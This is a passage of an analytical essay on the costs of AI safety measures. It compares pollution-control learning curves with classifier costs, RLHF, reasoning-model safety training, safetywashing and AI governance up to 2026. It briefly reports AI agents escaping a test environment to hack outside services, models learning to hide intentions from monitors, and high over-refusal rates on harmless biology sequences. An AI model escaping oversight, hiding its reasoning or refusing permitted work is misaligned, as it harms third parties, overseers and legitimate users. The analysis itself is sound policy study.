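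Scrubbers remove sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, from the exhaust gases of coal-fired power stations. They were among the most expensive pollution controls available for these plants, so few utilities would have bought them voluntarily. Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004) found in *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis* that utilities installed them after strict rules required or encouraged them to, first in Japan, then in the United States in the 1970s and in Germany after 1983.

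Rubin and colleagues compared cost estimates from different years for the same standard 500-megawatt power plant, so that differences between plants would not obscure the effect of better technology. From 1976 onwards, the capital cost of a scrubber fell by 11 percent with each doubling of the world's installed capacity. For the catalytic systems that remove nitrogen oxides, the equivalent fall was 12 percent. The scrubber figure slightly understates the progress, because later scrubbers could remove more of the sulphur dioxide.

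Scrubbers got more expensive at first because their designers had wrongly assumed that cheap materials would do and that problems such as corrosion would be easy to solve. The first installations proved unreliable, and engineers had to redesign them, which raised costs by up to a factor of five. According to Yeh and Rubin, costs began to fall in the 1980s, after a decade of experience. The overhead of an AI safety measure could similarly rise from an expected 10 percent to 50 percent before it fell. A government that judged the policy at that point might give up too early.

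In 1990 Congress capped US sulphur dioxide emissions and let power companies trade allowances to emit. Early industry estimates put the cost as high as $1,500 a ton. An allowance for one ton cost about $75 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999, according to *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999). Scrubbers typically removed about 95 percent of the gas, instead of the predicted 80 to 85 percent. Engineers also found that some older boilers could burn a mixture with up to 40 percent low-sulphur coal, when the original estimate was 5 percent.

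Some of the saving was luck, because railway deregulation and other changes unrelated to the rule would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway. The industry also had an obvious reason to exaggerate the cost before Congress voted. Innovation therefore accounts for much less than the full gap between $1,500 and $150.

### Whether rules usually cost less than predicted

Government forecasts are a fairer test, since regulators have less reason to exaggerate the cost of their own rules. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared predictions with later estimates for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

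In many cases, total costs were low because the rule did less than planned. Steel companies, for instance, spent far less than expected on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many didn't fully comply. The cost per unit of pollution removed is a better measure of innovation than total cost. For rules made by the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, Harrington and colleagues found that regulators underestimated the cost per unit about as often as they overestimated it.

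Sometimes the expected invention never arrived. Regulators hoped new smelting methods would protect workers from lead, but the only American smelter using one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. Companies mostly gave workers protective gear, and the air in the plants stayed heavily contaminated. Under a vehicle inspection programme, repairs cost slightly more than predicted and reduced emissions far less than expected. A rule requiring an extra brake light on cars cost about twice the forecast, though the researchers left this rule out of their sample.

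Rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable allowances, did better, in that regulators consistently overestimated their unit costs. The 1999 version of the study included only eight such rules, and economists may have chosen to study them partly because they like this kind of rule. Still, a company free to choose its own method will plausibly find a cheaper one. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) draws the same lesson from the Environmental Protection Agency's review of its mercury rule, and adds that flexibility also helps when something unexpected happens.

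A flexible rule for AI might set a maximum risk and let developers choose how to stay below it, whether through a non-agentic design, human approval or a method not yet invented. This would probably cost less than prescribing one design, but it would be harder to enforce because inspectors can't measure an AI system's risk as easily as they can measure sulphur dioxide.

### The Porter hypothesis

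In 1991, the business scholar Michael Porter made the bolder claim that environmental rules can prompt innovations that pay back some or all of the cost of complying. This became known as the Porter hypothesis.

After the United States limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a company introduced a process within a year that reduced exposure and also improved plastic production. Computerised fuel injection helped carmakers reduce emissions, fuel use and maintenance, but they might have introduced it anyway. Economists who doubt that regulation leads to such gains ask why companies would need a regulator to make them adopt a profitable technology.

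The broader evidence suggests that companies recover, at best, part of what they spend complying with environmental rules. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 11 industries in which every dollar of reported spending on pollution control raised total costs by about 80 cents, so savings elsewhere recovered about a fifth of the money. In a study of the steel industry, however, a dollar of such spending raised total costs by as much as $12. In models of the whole American economy, the long-run cost of environmental rules is also 30 to 50 percent higher than what companies spend directly, because higher prices affect other industries. It is reasonable to hope that innovation will reduce the cost of an AI safety rule, but not to count on the rule paying for itself.

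### Anthropic's safety classifiers

AI companies rarely publish the cost of the same safety measure at two times, but Anthropic has for its constitutional classifiers. These are AI filters that check conversations with its Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers needed 23 percent more computing power and refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these problems limited how practical the system was. The new version refuses 0.05 percent, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1 percent. Some of the drop in refusals may be chance, since the 2025 version's effect on refusals was not statistically significant in Anthropic's original test.

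The fall in computing cost matters more for competition. The 2025 classifiers raised running costs by well over 10 percent, the increase that worried Leike, and the 2026 version raises them by well under 10 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues first made the system about 50 percent more expensive, replacing the old pair of filters with one that reads each answer together with the question. They then reduced the cost in two steps:

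1. **A cheap first check.** A small filter read everything and passed about 10 percent of it to a larger one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.
2. **Reusing the model's own work.** The first check became a simple probe, which looks for signs of danger in numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its answer. With other changes to the filters, this cut the cost by a further factor of 8.

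Increasing 23 percent by half gives roughly 35 percent. Dividing that by 5.4 and then by 8 leaves a little under 1 percent, which agrees with Anthropic's figure. The new system also resisted attacks better in the company's tests.

Practice alone would hardly explain a 23-fold fall in cost. If each doubling of cumulative use cut the cost by 20 percent, that fall would take about 14 doublings, or a 17,000-fold increase in use, and the two papers appeared only a year apart. Most of the saving came from redesigning the system. This looks like induced innovation, although no law forced Anthropic to pay the original cost; the company wanted a safeguard it could afford to run.

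The average refusal rate also understates the burden on some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of general chemistry questions but 26 percent of expert ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the burden on chemists may have fallen as well.

Biologists still had reason to complain in August 2026. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models refused to assess genetic or protein sequences, whether because of filters or because of their training:

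| Model | Harmless sequences refused | Toxin sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |

Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8 but only slightly more toxins. A biologist who could choose between models would notice this at once, even if most users never saw a refusal.

Classifiers are added to an ordinary model, which can still act as an agent. Their history is good evidence that developers can make monitoring cheap to run, but much weaker evidence that they can do the same for designs that give up agency altogether. Developers can replace a large filter with a probe, but nothing similar will shorten the time a person needs to read and approve a plan.

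### When nobody buys the safer design

The main objection to relying on falling costs is that a design must be in use before anyone can learn from using it. If developers avoid a non-agentic system because it is expensive, it stays expensive. Meanwhile, they gain experience with agents and use the profits to improve them. This happens in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues when the government does nothing.

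A safety measure's overhead can rise even as the measure gets cheaper, if the AI system it protects gets cheaper faster. Suppose a measure adds 50 percent to the cost of an unprotected system, its cumulative use doubles twice a year, and its cost falls 12 percent with each doubling. Its cost then falls by about 23 percent a year. If the cost of the unprotected system falls by 50 percent a year, the overhead rises to 77 percent after one year and 120 percent after two.

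Unlike human labour, a classifier partly escapes this problem, because it runs on the same chips as the model it protects and benefits from many of the same improvements. Suppose the overhead of a non-agentic system is 40 percentage points for software and 10 for human review, relative to a rival whose cost stays the same. After 7.2 doublings at a learning rate of 20 percent, the software part has fallen to 8 points, but the total is still 18. More practice will never bring the total below 10 unless people also find a way to review less.

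Companies can also lose what they have learned. Lockheed's costs for its TriStar airliner fell as production grew in the early 1970s, then rose again after the company cut production in late 1975 and laid off experienced workers. If an AI safety agreement collapsed after a few years, companies might lose some of their skill in building non-agentic systems.

### Paying for the first versions

A government can pay for research before there is a market. The United States funded work on scrubbers from the 1960s, before its rules required them. In *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To*, Popp found diminishing returns to energy research. He also found that patents building on government patents filed since 1981 were 30 percent more likely than others to be cited themselves. Public money for LawZero, the nonprofit developing Bengio's Scientist AI, follows the same reasoning. But research alone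 may leave people too optimistic about costs, as the early estimates for scrubbers did.

Mandates give companies experience as well as a reason to do research, and one country's mandate can reduce costs elsewhere. Japan and Germany required catalytic systems to control nitrogen oxides years before the United States did. By the time American coal plants began installing them in 1993, foreign experience had helped bring down the expected cost. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in rich countries alone may avert a global disaster if the clean and dirty products are close enough substitutes.

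A European rule favouring non-agentic AI could therefore help even if the United States and China ignored it at first, provided there is time for non-agentic designs to become cheaper and spread. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, pollution builds up gradually, so the world can survive some delay before poor countries switch to clean technology. But a single dangerous AI system might do its damage before a European alternative became competitive.

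Without a mandate, developers can start with customers for whom the safety tax is small. Hospitals that need a doctor's signature on every treatment give up little by choosing an AI that only advises over one that acts on its own. Alignment research is another possible niche, because AI built for it doesn't have to win customers. Sales to hospitals would do most to help advisory AI spread to other fields if they led to improvements in the general technology, such as tools for checking the system's reasoning, and not just in its medical knowledge.

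Niche markets can sustain a technology without making it cheap enough for everyone. For decades, companies captured carbon dioxide for customers such as food processors and oil producers, and learned to do it with less energy. But when Yeh and Rubin wrote in 2011, nobody had built a system large enough for a full-size coal-fired power plant.

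## Safety methods that also improve performance

A developer who would sacrifice nothing for safety still has a reason to adopt a safety method that makes its product better, even without a mandate, a subsidy or a niche market. Such a method has a negative safety tax, meaning that it makes the system more useful or cheaper as well as safer. Headlights, for example, prevent accidents, but a taxi company would fit them anyway because they let its cars work at night.

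For markovial, the best case is a tax of zero. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, proposed a tax below zero in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, written soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company thinks the pull towards more capable AI is too strong to resist, and that researchers should therefore look for safety methods that add to capability. If a method's tax is zero, a developer has no reason to refuse it but no commercial reason to adopt it. The best case AE Studio can imagine is a method that eliminates the risk of extinction and improves performance so much that nobody could compete without it.

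AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* later compared this with the F-16 fighter. Military leaders had at first dismissed the plane's lightweight design as naive. The company is advocating its own research strategy, and a fighter aircraft is weak evidence about AI.

### Which unsafe system to compare with

AE Studio points out that GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than the raw model OpenAI made it from. Several readers objected to this comparison. Further training teaches a model to answer questions and to refuse dangerous ones, but only learning to answer makes it more useful. A developer who cared nothing for safety would still train the raw model to answer questions before selling it, and would skip only the training to refuse.

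Compared with the best unsafe system, a method has a negative tax only if developers can't get the extra performance without the extra safety. Headlights meet this condition because the light that shows the driver the road also shows the pedestrian. AE Studio hopes to find something similar in AI by building concern for other people into a system's goals, on the theory that many social skills depend on such concern. One reader objected that an agent pursuing its own goal can only do worse if it must also serve someone else's. The company replied that the other person's interests should be part of the agent's own goal. Nobody has built such a system, so this is still speculation.

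A safety method that improves performance can still have a cost if the same money would have improved performance more when spent directly on capability. For example, if $10 million spent on a safety method improves a model by 5 percent, but spending it on capability would have improved the model by 8 percent, the developer gives up 3 percentage points of improvement by choosing the safety method.

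### Training on human feedback

The main example of a negative tax is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a language model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. When Christiano began this work at OpenAI in 2017, most of the researchers he talked to thought it would need too much expensive human judgement to be practical.

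Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, including Christiano and Leike, used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Paid raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

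But the training also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues worried that losses like these would encourage people to use unaligned models. They reduced the losses by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, in which it learned to predict ordinary text. Scores recovered at least partly on every test, and the new model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still scored lower on translation and two reading tests. A simpler fix, penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, made the training less effective and never fully restored the lost scores.

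The final training runs took about 65 units of computing, an overhead of 1.8 percent on the 3,640 used for GPT-3. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that overhead equals a delay of a little over two days. The 1.8 percent excludes raters' and researchers' time, which Leike's estimate of 5 to 20 percent included.

Anthropic found that the effect of RLHF on performance depended on a model's size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) had reported that modest alignment measures didn't harm large models' performance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) then tested RLHF on models of many sizes. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on questions without worked examples and did as well as before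 on questions with them. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already trained on code. Researchers who measure the effect of safety training on small models, because those are cheap to train, may therefore mistake a performance gain for a loss.

These gains are relative to raw models, so they don't show how much the harmlessness part of the training reduced performance. Bai and colleagues found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model that had learned mainly to recognise helpful answers did much worse than chance at recognising harmless ones, and the reverse was also true. Models trained only to be helpful were also far easier to provoke into harmful answers. Larger reward models learned to recognise both more easily, which suggests that this loss, too, shrinks with size.

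InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. It produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked for a respectful answer, but its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when they asked for a toxic one. It was also more truthful, but much of its improvement came from following instructions more closely.

OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which had about 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, according to a UBS estimate quoted in a reader's comment on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). The other leading developers adopted the method too, though no law required it.

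### Measured costs in reasoning models

Safety training that came after RLHF has sometimes reduced performance more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One set of responses contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while the other, called SafeChain, contained long reasoning before the answer. The researchers then tested the models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions drew a harmful answer.

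| Model | Before safety training | Short refusals | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% correct, 60.4% harmful | 35.4% correct, 0.8% harmful | 51.5% correct, 30.8% harmful |
| DeepSeek-32B | 55.6% correct, 50.7% harmful | 40.4% correct, 6.3% harmful | 54.5% correct, 42.1% harmful |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% correct, 29.5% harmful | 34.8% correct, 1.2% harmful | 41.4% correct, 30.5% harmful |

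All three models started as the same ordinary model, which got 40.4 percent of the science questions right and gave harmful answers 16.7 percent of the time. Learning to reason raised their science scores but also made them give harmful answers more often. Short refusals nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but they also erased all the gains on the science test, and in two cases the model scored lower than the one it started from.

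Training on SafeChain's long reasoning examples preserved more accuracy, but the safety gains were smaller. LIMO-32B lost eight points of accuracy and became no safer. DeepSeek-32B lost only one point, or about two questions. SafeChain's responses came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training reduces accuracy less when the examples resemble what the model would have written itself.

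These are large taxes, but the training was crude. It took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips and, unlike InstructGPT's training, included nothing to preserve the model's other skills. The measure of harm was also rough. For example, the researchers treat a question asking for "the f word" in Spanish as harmful.

Later work has tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning, and a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes first teaching the model to reason about safety, then choosing examples of moderate difficulty, and then rewarding answers that a program can check. It defines the tax as the model's reasoning score before safety training minus its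 score afterwards, so a model that improves has no tax. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) covers several remedies, including merging models, and concludes that they usually leave a slight loss.

Reasoning doesn't have to make a released model less safe. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), researchers at Huawei compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. But the models came from different companies, so the ranking doesn't show what any developer gave up to make its model safe.

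### The risk of paying for capability research

A funder that backs only safety methods that developers will want is selecting for usefulness. Some of those methods will make AI safer, but others will win funding because they make it more capable. If usefulness and safety are unrelated, the ten most useful proposals out of a hundred will, on average, improve safety no more than ten drawn at random.

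Developers would have paid for the most useful work themselves, so the funder may have added little. If the funder did speed up that work, it may also have sped up the AI race and left less time for research with no commercial value.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often progress in safety is just progress in capability. They took 26 chatbots' results on 12 tests of things like mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and combined them into a single capability score for each chatbot. To do this, they used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of test results along which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the chatbots by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings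 are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33% |
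| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they studied largely measured capability. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress in safety, which they call "safetywashing". But the bigger model would probably also know more about biological weapons.

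With only 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39 percent could easily be due to chance, so the jailbreak result doesn't show that capable models are easier to attack. The chatbots also date from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't make a safety test good.

### Hendrycks's rule

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants researchers to improve safety relative to capability. Ren and colleagues, whose study was his idea, call this "differential safety progress". Researchers can test for it by checking whether a method makes a system safer than equally capable systems.

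Suppose that, among ordinary models, every 10 extra points of capability come with 8 extra points on a safety test. A method that adds 10 points of capability and 8 of safety has the same effect as using a bigger model. If it adds 11 points of safety for the same capability gain, it deserves credit for the extra 3. A method that lowers capability by 10 points and leaves safety unchanged deserves credit for 8, since an ordinary model that weak would have scored 8 points lower on the safety test.

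Hendrycks's rule therefore allows designs that make AI safer but less useful, while AE Studio's strategy rejects them. A method that satisfies both has to make the system more useful, and safer than expected for a system that useful. AE Studio accepts that presenting capability gains as safety is a real danger, so its disagreement with Hendrycks is mostly about whether to use safety methods that reduce usefulness.

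A method can do well on a safety benchmark that mostly tracks capability and still pass Hendrycks's test. Researchers only have to compare the same model with and without the method. Ren and colleagues doubt that this comparison is enough, because other researchers tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. Ren's group would rather build the control into the benchmark. The group also suggests that safety researchers not work on problems that bigger models will solve anyway.

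RLHF does fairly well on the test. InstructGPT, which was built on the same network as GPT-3, invented facts in 21 percent of its answers on tasks such as summarising, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But GPT-3 was worse at following instructions of any kind, so part of that improvement is also a gain in capability. The harmlessness training that Anthropic added passes more clearly, because it made models much less harmful while leaving them very helpful.

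### The dispute over human-feedback research

Christiano defended his own part in this research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought researchers needed to solve simple alignment problems before they could make a convincing case for working on harder ones. He also argued that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate one another in front of a human judge, use many of the same components as RLHF, and that researchers had to build RLHF to learn where it fails.

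He also thought others would have developed it anyway. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He argued that safety researchers were few and weren't trying to speed things up, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should be a small part of total progress.

One critic thought this estimate far too low. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that the product had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano attributed the success to the chat format, the easy access and the public's failure to notice how good language models had already become. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for its aggressive replies. Gwern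 guessed that it had not been through RLHF, and if that was right, imitation was a poor substitute.

Christiano and the critic were closer on the size of the effect than they first seemed. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was happy to accept that and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the money would do three to five times as much harm per dollar as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building AGI.

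Another reader objected that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, if others would have developed it anyway, or sped up dangerous AI, if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most scientific work mainly leads to things being done sooner or differently, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is right, but safety researchers would also have had RLHF eventually, so Christiano can claim credit only for the extra time they had to study it.

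Some critics worry more that RLHF hides problems. It trains a model to avoid behaviour people can recognise as bad, which may leave the bad behaviour they can't recognise and make everyone feel safer than they are. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF. He also doubted that leaving superficial problems unsolved would push companies to find deeper solutions, since they had plenty of other quick fixes to try. In an OpenAI experiment, penalising models for bad thoughts taught them to hide their intentions, which supports the critics' worry about hidden problems.

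Christiano wanted researchers working on RLHF to explain which important failure their work would address, such as very rare but catastrophic mistakes, or answers that people can't check. This is a stricter standard than whether developers will adopt the result, and it excludes much of the work that makes chatbots more pleasant.

### Whether a non-agentic design could pass both tests

The original GPT-3 only predicted text, and people strongly preferred the version that RLHF had turned into an assistant. That assistant was closer to an oracle than to an agent, so the most attractive product in 2022 was still non-agentic. A design that only predicts or answers questions now has to compete with agents.

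Some researchers would have preferred to keep language models as pure predictors and get useful work from them by carefully choosing the text they continue. Christiano suspected that, for a given level of usefulness, such a model would be about as dangerous as one trained with RLHF, though he was uncertain and thought only experiments could settle the question. He also expected people to ignore the approach unless they had a good reason to use it, because predicting web pages is probably a poor way to get things done. If he was right on both points, pure predictors would be less competitive than RLHF models without being much safer.

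A predictor's best chance may be calibration, which means being right as often as it claims to be. Suppose one medical adviser says it is 99 percent sure of every diagnosis and is right 95 percent of the time. Another says 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time. In 1,000 cases, doctors using the first would expect 10 mistakes and get 50, while doctors using the second would expect 100 and get 100. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, prefers the first adviser because it mixes calibration with accuracy:

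first adviser: (0.99 − 0.95)² + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.049

second adviser: (0.90 − 0.90)² + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09

The Brier score, for which lower is better, adds calibration error to a term that depends only on how often the system is right. Ren and colleagues found that across chatbots the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20 percent. A developer that advertises a good Brier score as a safety achievement may just have built a more accurate system. LawZero claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in its Scientist AI, but greater accuracy alone would not pass Hendrycks's test.

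Better calibration would improve both safety and performance. Ren and colleagues found that calibration errors were on average 11.5 percent larger in chatbots than in raw models. A non-agentic system at least as well calibrated as the raw model would be safer than an equally accurate chatbot, at least in this respect. Hospitals might also buy it, since they lose little by using AI that only advises and would benefit from knowing which diagnoses to check.

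Calibration alone does not make a non-agentic design safe, because a well-calibrated system could still have goals of its own. To apply Hendrycks's rule to that danger, researchers would need a test for hidden goals that they could run on predictors and agents of equal capability. None of the benchmarks in the Safetywashing study is such a test.

Outside places like hospitals, developers can also easily get all of the extra accuracy without the restraint. They can connect a well-calibrated predictor to an agent, which will then make better decisions about what to do next and remain just as free to act.

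## What AI governance from 2023 to 2026 shows about paying for safety

A company that could connect its predictor to an agent may decide not to because it has promised not to, a law forbids it, or it fears the result. By December 2026, there had been more than three years of promises and laws from AI companies and governments, along with frightening incidents. Few of these had much to do with non-agentic AI, but they show roughly how much people will give up for safety.

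### What each position predicts

If competition decides which safety methods survive, we would expect companies to keep their inexpensive safety promises and rewrite the expensive ones, especially when a rival is close behind. We would also expect legislators who fear losing the industry to weaken expensive rules before passing them. If coordination can absorb large costs, a rule that binds every serious rival should hold even after compliance becomes expensive.

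Many cases fit both the view that safety techniques must be competitive and the view that coordination can absorb their cost. Both views are consistent with a company keeping a promise that burdens it little, or dropping a burdensome promise that its competitors haven't made. The most informative case would be a binding rule that covers all the leading developers and places a heavy burden on each of them.

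### Promises

In March 2023 an open letter requested one of the largest sacrifices anyone has asked of AI laboratories, that they all stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a six-month delay is equivalent to multiplying the compute needed for training by nearly four. Bengio and Elon Musk signed the letter, but no leading developer stopped, and Musk founded a competitor, xAI, the same year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises an objection besides the lost progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

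The promises that companies did make were much easier to keep. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would let outside experts test their models before release, guard the models against theft and share information about risks. The companies faced no penalties for breaking these commitments, and several were already doing some of what they promised.

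At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold. Keeping that promise could be very expensive, but each company chose its own threshold.

Some companies were late in publishing even their safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a promise. xAI missed its own deadline for a final framework by about three months. A report costs a large company almost nothing, so haste or indifference probably explains these delays better than the size of the safety tax.

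OpenAI had made a more expensive promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to its share. OpenAI's own product teams wanted the same chips, so the promise could fail without any rival misbehaving.

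Two later changes refer to rivals directly. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, under which it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the decision, and it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

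In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Christiano's second premise, that a careful company can't bear a large cost alone, predicts both changes well. The changes also support the case for coordination, since both companies implied they would be stricter if their rivals were. The companies might be sincere, but one that wanted an excuse would write the same thing.

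### Laws

California came close to enacting a law that would have been expensive for AI developers. In August 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI opposed it and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied to the largest models even when their uses weren't risky and could miss dangerous smaller ones.

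A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require audits or prevent a release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its own safety policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and follow another.

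New York dropped the provision of its RAISE Act that would have cost developers the most. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 forbade developers to release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. When it takes effect in January 2027, it will mostly require disclosure. Neither the act nor Illinois's SB 315, another state measure aimed at frontier developers, requires them to build a particular kind of AI.

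The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce the most serious risks and report incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, or $600 million for the company in the example above. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But developers choose how to reduce the risks, so they can keep selling agents if they show that the agents are safe enough.

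A separate part of the Act covers AI systems for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Most of this part's requirements were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The technical standards weren't ready, and companies had complained about the burden.

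| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Disclosure | Outside audits | Can block or delay a release | Particular design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full shutdown |
| SB 53 | In force | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Mostly to regulators | Regulators can test | Yes | No |
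| EU rules for high-risk uses | Postponed | Yes | For some systems | Yes | Human oversight |

On the whole, the cheaper provisions survived. The main exception is the EU's power to withdraw a model, which could be very expensive for a company if the Commission used it. People who stress competition would expect this pattern, since legislators removed much of the cost before any company had to pay it. But the pattern doesn't show that companies would have broken an expensive law once it was in force.

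### Pauses and delays in 2026

No binding rule required the largest safety costs. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents also hacked four other services that OpenAI didn't name. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's Preparedness Framework.

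According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the attack by immediately ceasing to run its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published this account on 18 August. Many other Astra projects had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, and safety research had priority.

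OpenAI says the new security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run them. If the monitored work takes up half of a project's computing, the whole project needs 10 percent more, which delays it by about 13 days. The 20 percent increase in running costs is twice the one that worried Leike, but OpenAI accepted it for internal work, where no customer compares prices.

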